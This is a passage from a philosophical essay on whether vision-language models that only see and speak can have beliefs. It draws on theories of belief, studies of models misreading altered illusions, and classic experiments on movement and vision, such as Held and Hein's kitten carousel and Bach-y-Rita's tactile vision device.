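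Verheggen's reasoning supports her conclusion only if the world itself can't correct a solitary person. That is hard to accept in the example of the stone on the ice, since Robinson doesn't decide that the stone has bounced. A defender can answer that he would still need to have settled what counts as a stone, but it isn't obvious that he needs a second person's help to do so. It seems safer to treat success at triangulation as good evidence that a speaker has the idea of error, and not as the only possible source of that idea.

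Creatures that don't talk can give evidence of belief through what they do. Ludwig recalls Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a squirrel and barks up the wrong tree. Davidson doubted that the dog has any belief, but people explain its behavior by supposing that it thinks the squirrel is up there, and they have no better explanation. The dog's mistake shows in where it runs and what it barks at, whereas a perception-only model's mistake about a mug shows only in the words it goes on to produce.

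## Does a state count as a belief if it guides only speech?

Suppose the woman at the table points her camera at a mug and asks whether it is safe there. A perception-only model replies that part of the base sticks out over the edge and that a knock would make the mug fall. Suppose also that this reply came from a state inside the network that is about the overhang, here called the overhang state. A dog that thinks a squirrel is up a tree runs there and barks, but the overhang state leads only to a sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for belief, mostly because they disagree about whether answering a question is an action and whether something that wants nothing can believe anything.

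### Belief as something to act on

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey gave a simple version of the view that beliefs are for acting on. In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), he considered a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. On this view, the chicken's belief is about poison because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if they are poisonous and useless if they aren't.

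An answer can be useful in the same way, since the model's warning helps the woman if the mug overhangs and wastes her time if it doesn't. Unlike the chicken's caution, though, the warning is useful to someone else. A fuel gauge's true readings also help somebody else, and nobody thinks the gauge believes anything. So whether the model's state counts as a belief depends on whether anything is useful to the model. True answers may have earned rewards in training, but those rewards only adjusted its parameters, and it gains nothing from a true answer in ordinary use.

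Ramsey set aside his chicken example and spent most of the essay on beliefs that people express in words, but he still ended by tying a sentence's meaning to the actions that asserting it would lead to or, more vaguely, to its possible causes and effects. The model fits the vaguer wording well, because the mug helps to cause its sentence and the sentence may cause the woman to move the mug. Whether the model fits the stricter wording is less clear, because the only bodily action that follows is the woman's.

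Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), quoted in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), defines belief and desire together as dispositions to act. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's wants if that belief, along with one's others, were true. The woman pushes the mug back because she believes it overhangs and wants it unbroken. If she wanted it broken, the same belief would lead her to leave it alone.

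This pairing makes it hard to read a belief off a single answer. Suppose the overhang state gives the overhang a probability p, and that training penalised a missed overhang L times as heavily as a false alarm. The model does best by giving a warning whenever

p · L > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + L)

If a false warning is as bad as a missed overhang, the model should warn when it puts the probability of an overhang above 0.5. If a missed overhang is four times as bad, it should warn above 0.2. So the same warning can come from a model that thinks an overhang is likely or from one that thinks it is unlikely but was trained to be cautious. Pushing the mug back is just as ambiguous in a person, who might do it on a one-in-twenty chance of an overhang because it takes so little effort.

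In "Truth and Probability" (written in 1926), Ramsey showed how to infer both a person's beliefs and her desires from her choices among bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why this method doesn't carry over to language models. A researcher can offer a model a bet that pays a dollar if the mug overhangs, but the model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look for beliefs inside the network, where they can inspect and change every number.

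Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to count text as action. They point out that much human action now takes place in text, and they see no reason why a person who could act only by writing should lack beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments by Mei and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. What a player writes in this game affects what happens next, as a physical action would. A GPT-3 version of ChatGPT that had already played the responder tended to offer more when it became the proposer.

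The person confined to writing is a less helpful comparison than she seems, because she presumably still gets hungry or bored and writes for reasons of her own. A perception-only model's closest equivalent to a desire is the user's instruction. If the woman says that she cares only about stains, the model gives a different answer about the same picture. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that this weakens the case even for software agents that write and test code over many steps, since their apparent desires depend on the prompt.

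Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) traces desires to the states that let rewards train a creature, as hunger lets food train a rat. A rat that has learned to press a bar for food presses it when hungry but not when full. A perception-only model has no state corresponding to being full, and it keeps answering after its developers stop giving the rewards that shaped its habits. On Dretske's account, learning may have given the overhang state control over the model's answer because of what that state indicates, which is how he thought beliefs come to explain behaviour. But the model lacks the changing wants that combine with a rat's beliefs.

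### Belief as a pattern in what something does

Other philosophers don't require any particular kind of action. Eric Schwitzgebel, in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), holds that to believe something is to fit, closely enough, a stereotype made up of dispositions. Someone who believes that a mug overhangs the edge of a table will tend to say so when asked, keep the cat off the table, feel alarmed when somebody bumps it, and infer that the floor may soon be wet. No single disposition is necessary. He also allows that someone may have so many of the dispositions and lack so many others that there is no simple answer to whether she believes it.

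The model seems to be such a case. It says that the mug overhangs and can draw conclusions from that, but it does nothing about the cat and, as far as anyone knows, feels no alarm. Circumstances can excuse a missing disposition. A paralysed woman who sees the overhang doesn't reach for the mug, but she would if she could, and she may well be anxious about it. It is harder to say what the model would do if it could, because connecting it to an arm would mean adding a program and probably more training. That would make it a different system, whose dispositions would be weak evidence about those of the original.

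Daniel Dennett argues in "True Believers" (1981) that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, it has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it in doing so. He applied this even to a thermostat, and argued that as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting, fewer interpretations of its states will fit. A thermostat's one state could concern the temperature of a room or the level of a tank, depending on what it is wired to. A perception-only model has rich input but only one kind of output, though that output is much more varied than a thermostat's because a question can be about almost anything.

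On Dennett's test, a model believes what a picture shows only if attributing that belief to it predicts its answers better than the alternatives do. One alternative is that the model says whatever is usually true of things of that kind. The two make the same predictions for ordinary photographs but different ones for pictures such as the five-legged pumas and four-striped logos of Vo and colleagues. Most answers about those pictures followed common knowledge instead of the picture, so an interpreter predicts the models better by giving them general beliefs about pumas than by giving them beliefs about the puma shown. The models did much better at saying which ordinary objects a picture contained, so whether the test attributes beliefs about a picture to them would depend on the question asked.

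### Belief as an internal state with a role

Jerry Fodor and others identify a belief with an internal representation that has the right role in its owner's reasoning and decisions. The owner's physical abilities matter less on this view. Goldstein and Levinstein think a language model can more easily qualify as having beliefs on this view than on views like Dennett's, partly because researchers can study its internal states directly. They add that even for Fodor a belief generally can't be entirely separate from desires, and that a representation may not count as a belief if it guides behaviour only under some wordings of a question.

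Stephen Stich argued in "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978) that beliefs combine freely with the rest of what a person thinks, a further condition that doesn't involve movement. He denied that states serving one narrow process, such as the cues the visual system uses to judge depth, are beliefs, because they don't combine in this way. A belief that the mug overhangs can combine with a belief about cats, or about the price of mugs, to support a new conclusion. If a model's overhang state affects only its answer to "Is the mug near the edge?", it is more like a depth cue. If it also changes the model's advice about the cat, its guess at what will be on the floor tomorrow and its list of things to tidy, it does much of what a belief does, even though it affects only what the model says.

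The accounts give these verdicts on the model that reports the mug:

| Account | Is answering a question an action? | Does belief need wants? | Verdict on the overhang state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey's chicken | Yes, if the answer is useful to whoever gives it | Something must count as useful | Doubtful, since the warning is useful to the woman |
| Stalnaker | Yes, if it serves a want | Yes, by definition | A belief only if the model has wants, perhaps borrowed from the user |
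| Dretske | Yes, if learning tied it to the state because of what the state indicates | Yes | Part of what a belief needs |
| Schwitzgebel | It shows one disposition among many | Not strictly, but many of the dispositions involve them | No simple yes or no |
| Dennett | Yes | Yes, but the interpreter assigns both together | A belief where this predicts answers best |
| Fodor and Stich | It can be, but reasoning matters more | Some connection to them | A belief if it feeds into reasoning widely |

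None of the six rules out belief in the model merely because its output is speech. Whether the model has wants is a bigger problem than its lack of a body, though the two are related, because most of the wants that human beliefs help satisfy concern the believer's own body and surroundings.

### Shanahan's pot

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) considers it harmless to say that a phone "thinks" its owner is in the car park, because nobody takes this seriously. For belief in the full sense, he requires a system that can update what it holds to be true in light of evidence from the world it shares with us. In his view, a network that only predicts the next word doesn't meet this condition, and adding a simple program that turns it into a chatbot doesn't change that.

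Shanahan then asks whether a user's image could stand in for the world. He imagines a vision-language model that forms hypotheses about an image, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and is trained further not to repeat the false ones. Talk of belief would then be "less problematic". But most such models at the time had fixed parameters, and he argues that their words were merely correlated with the image, whereas human words are causally connected to the things they describe. A model may say that a picture shows a dog more because of a kennel in the background than because of the dog.

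Shanahan's example is better than his general claim. The experiments with altered pictures show that changing an image often changes the answer, so the connection between them is causal. But some of the models Lan and colleagues tested kept reporting a baseball glove after an editor had replaced it, which is the kennel problem. Shanahan also asks for a guarantee that the word goes with the dog, but people can't offer one either, since they may mistake a fox for a dog at dusk. People can check their judgments, though. The training he imagined, which corrects a model for false claims about images, has since become closer to ordinary practice, but developers still normally fix the parameters before anybody uses the model.

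SayCan's language model had learned language from text alone, and Shanahan recommended as much caution in attributing beliefs to the robot as to a chatbot. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, puts less weight on how a system learned language and more on what it can do. He denies making any metaphysical claim about what language models really are. He orders systems from the bare network to chatbots, then models that take images, models that use tools, and finally systems with real or simulated bodies, and says the need for caution gradually lessens along this sequence.

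His test case is a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can walk over, look in and report back, and he thinks the word "belief" was originally used for situations like this. A chatbot can't do this. A perception-only model with a live camera can see into the pot if somebody holds the camera over it, and it can change what it says when it sees the water. It can't decide to go and look, but it could say "Tilt the phone down a little", and if the person holding it did so, the request would serve the same purpose as a step towards the pot. Asking for the view it needs is therefore better evidence that a model has beliefs than describing the view it gets.

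Goldstein and Levinstein discuss vision-language models in reply to the objection that a language model's symbols have no connection to the world. They first argue that the objection assumes too simple a causal condition. A barometer reading represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both. They then argue that a capable enough system could form hypotheses about what produced its text. Their example is Bender and Koller's octopus, which taps the cable between two islanders, learns to imitate their messages, and then has to respond to messages about a newly invented catapult. They think it is unclear whether the octopus can represent the catapult. Finally, they say the objection is fragile because vision-language models put words and pictures into a shared space and so gain a form of sensory grounding.

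An octopus that also received photographs from the island could see the catapult, so this last point is a fair objection to anyone who relies only on the lack of sensory input. But it supports only the claim that the model represents things, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves deny that representation is enough for belief. The point also assumes that a model shown a picture of a thing can use what it knows about that thing by name. Experiments can test this assumption.

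### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for calling such a state belief-like. They wrote about text, but the standards apply to pictures with little change.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs. The test should use obvious questions, such as whether there is a chair in the room, as one would when starting to interpret a foreign speaker. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because a state can track something else that coincides with truth in the test examples. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to pick out true sentences from a model's internal states, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts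 fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. With pictures, a state that seems to represent "there is a mug here" could instead represent "a caption would probably mention a mug".

Coherence requires the state to treat sentences with the same meaning alike and to respect logical relations among sentences. A model that accepts that the cup is to the right of the dog should accept that the dog is to the left of the cup. Uniformity requires truth to take the same form across subjects, so that a method for reading a model's beliefs about cities would also work for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, citing research that suggests a network may represent even positive and negative sentences about cities along different directions. They admit that this standard is partly for our convenience and that better methods of reading networks could make it easier to satisfy.

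The use requirement bears most directly on whether a state that guides only speech counts as a belief. The model must tend to draw on the state, in a way appropriate to a belief, when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the state and observing the output, with no physical action needed. In one illustration, a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and recommends the umbrella. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, the state was guiding the advice. Researchers could also change the overhang state while keeping the photograph the same, and see whether the model alters its advice about the cat as well as its report about the edge.

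Coherence in answers about pictures is the easiest of the four to measure from outside. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* pairs opposite questions about each image, such as whether two circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes. GPT-5 gave opposite answers, as it should, 92.32% of the time, but both answers were right only 61.24% of the time and both were wrong 31.08% of the time. The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model gave the same answer to both questions 46.82% of the time, so its "yes" or "no" revealed very little about what it took the image to show.

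GPT-5 may have a belief even though its answers are consistently wrong, since a false belief can also be coherent. But the correct answers were obvious to anyone looking at the image, so the belief may be about the usual version of a famous figure rather than the figure in the picture.

### Knowing a thing by name and by sight

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can use what they know about a thing when they see it. It compares two versions of the same question. One names the thing, for example by asking when Stonehenge gained legal protection, and comes with an uninformative image such as random pixels. The other asks about "the landmark in the image" and comes with a photograph of Stonehenge. One model, LLaVA with a 7-billion-parameter language model, correctly answered 1882 when the question named Stonehenge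 but answered 1970 when it relied on the photograph.

A model might fail the second version because it doesn't recognise Stonehenge or doesn't know the date. The researchers therefore kept a question only if the model could identify the object in the photograph and could answer the question when given both the photograph and the name. They also dropped questions that the model could guess from an uninformative image. On average, 792 image-question pairs remained for each combination of model and dataset. The datasets covered everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits.

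Across seven models, answers were correct 84.70% of the time when the question named the thing and 42.05% of the time when only the picture identified it. The gap was wider with digits. Models that could add 17 to a written "5", and could say that an image showed a 5, got 98.66% of sums right when the digit was written and 31.28% when it appeared only in an image.

The filter somewhat favours the named version, because it kept only questions the model had already answered correctly with the name present. But that can't explain why a model that has identified a 5 fails to add 17 to it. In Stich's terms, the state the picture produces is poorly integrated with the rest of what the model knows. It can lead the model to say "Stonehenge" without leading it to the facts it recalls when given the name.

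The instructions required the models to answer directly. A model that could first write "This is Stonehenge" would have the name in its context and could presumably do better. If so, speech is part of how these systems believe, because what a model writes becomes input to its next step. People also sometimes work things out by talking to themselves, but someone who sees a friend's face doesn't usually need to say the friend's name before remembering his nut allergy.

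Ashok and colleagues also found that when LLaVA successfully linked the picture to its knowledge, the probability of the final answer began to rise in earlier layers than when it failed. Classifiers reading the internal states flagged unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy. The states therefore carry information about the failure, but the wrong answers suggest that the model mostly doesn't use it. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

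### How things look and how they are

Someone who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure, one with arrowheads pointing in and the other with arrowheads pointing out, knows that they are equal, but one still looks longer to her, so her belief differs from how the lines look. A perception-only model that could hold a judgment that differs from how it perceives things would have something more like a belief than a state that turns a picture directly into words.

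Models can give the right answer to a famous illusion because they have read about it. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested this by drawing pictures that resemble ten well-known illusions but contain no trick. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, the lines differ widely in length, and he paired the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit with a plain duck. He also made simpler control pictures and asked eight models questions about all the pictures, such as which line was longer.

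In Ullman's study, the three strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the real illusions but also called most of the lookalikes illusions. They called some of the controls illusions too, which surprised Ullman. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they reported nearly every lookalike as an illusion. The other five models did poorly throughout. The study is small, with ten illusions and lenient marking, and the user's false description of the picture might briefly mislead a person too. But a person would look again and see that one line is much longer. The models seem to have matched the picture to a familiar type and reported what people say about that type.

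GPT-5 showed the same weakness on a larger set. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, it answered both opposite questions correctly for 91.72% of the original illusions, and for only 4.45% once the researchers had altered the figures so that the usual answer was wrong. To check whether the alterations were simply hard to see, they removed the parts that cause the illusion and made the same changes. Accuracy on these controls fell from 96.55% to 52.24%. Dividing one drop by the other gives

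87.27 / 44.31 ≈ 1.97

so the alteration did about twice as much damage when the familiar figure was there. For the Qwen models the ratio was below 1, which the researchers take as a sign that those models had trouble seeing the difference in the first place.

Newer models seem to come closer to separating belief from appearance. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking on and off. The prompts ranged from one that gave a false hint, to one that neutrally asked how the picture looks, to one that gave the true answer and then asked how the picture looks. One prompt asked only for the physical fact.

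When the question was which line is actually longer, both settings of Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku did so 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When the question was which line looks longer, the illusory answers came back, and telling the models the truth first didn't remove them. Since the wording of that last prompt invites a model to name one side, Watanabe also drew each figure with its misleading parts reversed, so that the illusion favoured the other side, and computed

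D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

A model that simply preferred "top" would score 0.5. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking scored 0.85, so its answers mostly followed the drawing. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, close to chance.

Some of this still came from the models recognising the figure. In Kanizsa's triangle, people see a triangle whose corners seem to lie on three notched discs. When the notches faced outwards, so that people would see no triangle, the models reported one 90% to 100% of the time. In a check before the main run, summaries of their thinking showed them naming the illusion and its typical answer before giving their own. Watanabe concludes that we can't tell from the data whether the lines look unequal to a model or it has learned how people describe such lines. He tested two models from one company and no human subjects.

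The correct answers about physical facts are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the illusions that compared two lines, discs or shades, the two were equal, so a model that recognised the type of illusion and answered "same" would be right every time. In three of the four settings, the models nearly always detected real differences of 10%, but those images lacked the misleading parts. Elsewhere, GPT-5 failed when a real difference and a familiar illusion appeared together, a combination this study didn't include.

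An ordinary photograph of a mug can mislead in the same way as a famous figure. If the camera is low and in front of the table, a mug standing well back can seem to be at the edge. A model that tells the woman the mug looks close to falling but may not be, and advises her accordingly, would be separating appearance from fact in a case where textbooks don't give the answer. She can lean over to check, while the model has to ask her for another view.

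## Does seeing itself depend on being able to move?

Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that seeing is partly a matter of moving, so a system that can't move doesn't fully perceive. If they are right, being unable to move for a better look limits a model's perception, not just its ability to check its answers. A perception-only model would then lack part of perception as well as all of motor action, so it wouldn't be midway between a text-only model and an animal.

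### Knowing how the view would change

The best-known version of this claim comes from O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They describe seeing as a way of exploring, guided by practical knowledge of how sensory input changes with movement. They call these regular changes sensorimotor contingencies. Some come from the eye, such as the way the image on the retina shifts when the eye turns and disappears when it blinks. Others come from the things we look at. Turning a pitcher can make its handle disappear behind the body and come back, which doesn't happen with a bottle. For O'Regan and Noë, seeing the thing as a pitcher involves knowing this, even if the viewer could never put it into words.

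They set two conditions for vision. The perceiver must be exploring its surroundings in a way that these regularities govern, and it must be using its mastery of them at the time. Mastery from earlier exploration isn't enough. To be aware of what it sees, the perceiver must also draw on this mastery in thinking, planning or speaking.

None of this excludes machines. O'Regan and Noë give the example of a missile that homes in on an aeroplane. When the missile turns left, the aeroplane shifts right in its sights, and the guidance system has to allow for that. If the guidance breaks down, the camera still registers the aeroplane, but the system no longer uses the information properly. A perception-only model can use a photograph when generating text, but nothing it does changes where the mug appears in the next picture.

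Movement can also supply information that no single reading contains. O'Regan and Noë reproduce an example from Lenay and colleagues, in which a person wears a single photocell on one arm and keeps it pointed at a lamp. Take the length of the upper arm as the unit of distance. If the upper arm is at angle α and the forearm bends by β at the elbow, the lamp's distance L from the shoulder is

L = sin α − cos α · tan(α + β)

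Suppose the upper arm swings 60 degrees towards the lamp, starting from α = 0. The forearm's direction has to turn by 30 degrees to stay on a lamp one unit away, but by only about 3.5 degrees if the lamp is seven units away. The photocell registers only light, but the person can work out the distance from how the light varies with the movement. She doesn't have to move her own arm for the formula to work, because she would have the same information if somebody else moved it and she could feel the angles.

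### Testing a model of the world

The other form of the claim comes from active inference, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction fails, a creature can revise its model of the world or act to make the input match the prediction. *A tale of two densities* states the link in a strong form, holding that perception depends on action because a creature's own actions help produce what it observes.

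Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues apply this to AI in *Generating meaning* (2024). They argue that an animal's model of the world has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its actions, whereas generative AI learns passively. Animals can intervene on their surroundings, so they keep testing their best models, and Pezzulo and colleagues consider this essential for genuine understanding. If a child lifts a mug she thinks is empty and it is full, she can tell from its weight at once that she was wrong. A network trained on captioned pictures of mugs is corrected only for predicting the wrong caption.

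One could accept this argument about understanding and still hold that the network sees. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) extend the argument to perception in *Shared worlds, shared minds*. They point out that almost every sensation a living thing has follows an action, such as an eye movement, while current generative models can't choose what to attend to. They concede that agency may be unnecessary given large and varied enough data, because the data might contain every relevant regularity. But they doubt that this would work without limits, since a system that can't experiment is confined to what its data contain.

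Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply from within active inference. They regard a language model's words as actions, because people read them, carry out the plans in them and publish them online, where they can end up in later training data. They argue that a model's passivity is a matter of degree, and that what it lacks is fast feedback from its actions to its perceptions. When they wrote, developers trained a new generation of models about once a year, so the effects of a model's words could take that long to reach a successor. Feedback within a conversation is faster. They were writing about text, but a live camera strengthens their point, because if a model asks the woman to turn the mug and she does, the next frame shows the result.

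### Three ways of depending on movement

"Seeing depends on movement" can mean at least three things, and different evidence bears on each:

- **Development.** A creature must have moved in order to acquire the ability to see.
- **Exercise.** A creature must move, or at least be able to move, whenever it sees.
- **Content.** What a creature sees consists partly of expectations about how things would look if it or they moved. To see a mug as round at the back is partly to expect a curved surface from the other side.

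O'Regan and Noë hold both the exercise claim and the content claim. They require a perceiver to be using its mastery now, and they identify an object's visible shape with the ways its appearance would change. Pezzulo and colleagues mostly make the development claim, which is about how a creature acquires its model of the world.

A perception-only model would fail to meet the requirements of the development and exercise claims, unless processing a picture counts as a kind of movement. It could meet those of the content claim, because that claim doesn't specify how a system must acquire its expectations. Someone paralysed as an adult could meet the requirements of both the development and content claims. She would be a counterexample to the exercise claim, or at least to versions that require more than moving the eyes.

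### Two kittens in a carousel

The classic evidence on development is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in darkness and, for three hours a day, put each pair in a lit apparatus with patterned walls. The kittens were attached to opposite ends of a bar that turned around a central post. One walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola. Both kittens therefore received nearly the same changing view, but only one controlled it.

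The active kittens learned to stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and to blink at an approaching object. Held and Hein also tested both groups on the visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned floor just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all 12 trials, while the passive ones chose the deep side about half the time. After two days of running free in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the paw and cliff tests too.

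The design rules out the explanation that the passive kittens had seen less. But the main tests measured what the kittens did with their paws and feet. The passive kittens' pupils responded normally to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they weren't blind in any ordinary sense. They may have seen the drop without learning how to respond to it.

A 1970 follow-up by Hein, Held and Gower supports the same conclusion. Each kitten walked with one eye covered and rode with the other eye covered. It later guided its movements well only with the eye that had been open while it walked. Because the difference was between two eyes of the same animal, it counts against the idea that passive kittens did badly because they were frightened or sluggish. It also suggests that walking taught the kittens to connect what an eye takes in with movements of the limbs, which is a narrower skill than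 seeing.

The passive kittens could still move their heads and eyes. Hein and colleagues later immobilised kittens' eyes surgically and concluded in 1979 that eye movements start the development of visually guided movement. That result is more worrying for a system that can't move at all, but the study was still about guiding movement by sight, which a perception-only model never has to do.

### What passive viewers learn

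Richard Walk and colleagues reported in the 1980s that dark-reared kittens could learn to tell the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side without walking, if they had something interesting to watch, in this case toy cars racing round a track. This suggests that attention to moving things can produce some of the learning that Held and Hein attributed to self-movement.

Human babies show a similar gap between registering depth and acting on it. In 1970, Joseph Campos and colleagues placed babies younger than four months on the glass of a visual cliff. Their heart rates slowed more over the deep side, usually a sign of interest at that age, so they registered a difference long before they could crawl. Babies generally become wary of the deep side later, around the time they start to move about. In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod, which the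 babies didn't control, moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. The babies then looked longer at two separate pieces than at a whole rod, as though the pieces surprised them.

Active viewers still seem to have an advantage. In 1999, Harman, Humphrey and Goodale had some adults rotate unfamiliar three-dimensional objects on a screen while others watched recordings of the same rotations. Those who had controlled the rotation later recognised the objects more efficiently. Since both groups saw the same images, control made the difference, perhaps by making people attend to the views they had chosen. But the passive group also learned to recognise the objects, so control helped people learn them but was not necessary.

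### Blind people with a camera

The most striking evidence for the sensorimotor account comes from a device that Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues developed in the late 1960s, which turns pictures into touch. Active Archives' *A vision substitution system* reproduces a description of the 1969 version. That version had 400 vibrating points in a 20 by 20 grid, 12 millimetres apart, built into the back of a dental chair. The user sat against the grid and aimed a television camera with a zoom lens at objects on a table or around the room. The description mentions six blind subjects.

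O'Regan and Noë report that in the earliest trials, when the camera was fixed, blind subjects mostly failed to identify the objects in front of it. They succeeded only when they could move the camera themselves, and they then came to experience the objects as out in front of them instead of on their skin. O'Regan and Noë treat this as empirical confirmation of their theory's central claim.

The original researchers made a weaker claim in their summaries. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reported that people quickly came to locate objects outside themselves once they controlled the camera, and that blind and sighted people acquired the skill in very similar ways. *Perceptual Findings with the Vision-Substitution System* (White, 1970) reported that control "greatly facilitated" this, which leaves open whether control is necessary.

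The comparison with a fixed camera also can't separate the benefit of controlling the view from the benefit of having more than one view, a problem Held and Hein had avoided. A fixed camera produces a still pattern on the skin, while a moving one produces a changing pattern with more information, such as how objects shift relative to each other. To show that control matters, the researchers would have had to play one person's changing patterns to another person who wasn't holding the camera.

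One anecdote suggests that control becomes unnecessary after learning. O'Regan and Noë retell Bach-y-Rita's story of a well-trained subject who was using the device when the camera's zoom was moved, which made the pattern on his back suddenly grow. He threw his head back and raised his arms in front of him, as if something were approaching. He was startled, so he had presumably not moved the zoom himself, yet he experienced the object as in front of him and coming closer. If so, practice with the camera had taught him to experience the patterns as things in space, even when he did not cause the change.

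Other evidence suggests that even the practice isn't always required. Blindfolded people using The vOICe, a device that turns images into sound, have identified images at better than chance with no training beyond an explanation of the conversion rules. But they had a lifetime of ordinary seeing and moving, so their success doesn't show what someone who had never moved could do.

### Seeing without moving the eyes

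O'Regan and Noë consider an objection to the exercise claim, that people can see pictures shown too briefly for their eyes to move. An eye movement takes about 150 milliseconds to begin. In experiments by Potter, people picked out a target from a series of pictures that changed every 125 milliseconds. Thorpe and colleagues found that 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, brain activity already differed depending on whether it contained an animal.

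O'Regan and Noë answer that such pictures show familiar things, so people may rely on a few distinctive features, and that this is seeing only in an exceptional sense. They support this with an experiment by Nazir and O'Regan in which people had to learn three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters. Each symbol vanished as soon as the person's eyes moved from its centre. People needed hundreds of trials to tell the three symbols apart, and often failed to recognise them when they appeared as little as half a degree from where they had learned them. O'Regan and Noë also cite a finding that people can't count more than four dots when the dots stay fixed relative to the retina.

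These results show that people depend on eye movements more than they realise, especially for unfamiliar things. But the participants did eventually learn the symbols with their eyes still. Calling this a lesser kind of seeing saves the theory only by using the theory itself to decide which cases count. A human eye also sees sharply only near the centre of its view, while the usual vision encoder processes every patch at the same resolution. O'Regan and Noë deny that blurred peripheral vision explains the results, because the shapes were large enough to make out. They grant that interference between neighbouring shapes may be part of the explanation. Either way, the difficulty could be specific to human eyes and not carry over to networks.

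Models resemble people who rely on a few distinctive features of familiar things, as when some models reported four legs on a five-legged puma. O'Regan and Noë would probably say that such a model hasn't seen the puma in the normal sense. But models answered other questions from the picture correctly, and people who can move also misread familiar things at a glance. The errors may therefore come from poor use of the picture and not from being unable to move.

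The evidence therefore best supports a narrow version of the development claim, in which an animal's own movements matter for learning to guide movement by sight and help with learning to recognise things. It doesn't show that a system must move to detect what is in front of it, and the exercise claim in particular looks too strong. The kitten and camera studies provide little evidence about the content claim, because they don't measure what the subjects expected to see from other positions. A perception-only model could in principle learn such expectations from video, and experiments that compare training with and without action are relevant to whether it does.

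### Cropping and zooming

Some models now select which parts of an image to enlarge. The model first receives a shrunken copy of the whole image. It then writes the coordinates of a region, and a separate program crops that region from the original file and enlarges it. The vectors for the enlarged region join the model's context, and the model either answers or writes the coordinates of another region.

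In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, a mug might be 400 pixels wide, with 40 of those pixels hanging over the edge of a table. If software shrinks the whole picture to a width of 224 pixels, the mug takes up about 22 pixels and the overhang about 2, a small part of one 14-pixel patch. If it first crops the picture to a region 800 pixels wide around the mug and then shrinks that to 224, the mug takes up 112 pixels and the overhang about 11, most of a patch.

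A standard test of this skill, called V*, has 191 high-resolution photographs with questions about small objects. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model, which could crop and zoom while reasoning, scored 95.7% on V*, against 69.7% for its earlier o1 model, though the two models also differed in other ways. DeepEyes, a 2025 research project, gives a closer comparison because it started from an open model with 7 billion parameters and used rewards to train it to zoom. The score rose from about 71% to about 90%, though some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than the zooming. In January 2026, Google reported that letting its Gemini 3 Flash model run code to crop and mark up pictures improved results on most vision benchmarks by 5% to 10%.

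A model can benefit from cropping without deliberately choosing the region. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) describes a method that crops a picture automatically, using signals inside the network that show which parts of the picture most affect it. The method raised LLaVA-1.5's score on V* from about 42% to about 62% without any training. So a large part of the benefit comes from having more pixels on the right object, however the region is chosen.

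This suggests a version of the carousel experiment for models. One copy of a network chooses its crops, and a second copy receives the same picture, requests and crops without having made the choices. If the parameters stay fixed, the second copy must give every answer the same probability as the first, because the probabilities depend only on the sequence in its context. So a network has no equivalent of the walking kitten's advantage while it is answering a question. Choosing can still matter by determining which crops arrive, or by shaping the parameters during training.

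Cropping is also a very limited kind of movement, because it only selects from a file that already exists. Write X for the full file, C for a crop of it, Q for the question and A for the answer. Since C is computed from X,

I(A; X, C | Q) = I(A; X | Q)

so the crop adds no information to the full file. It helps only because the model started with a shrunken copy that had lost some detail. If the photograph shows the mug's smooth back, no crop will reveal the handle.

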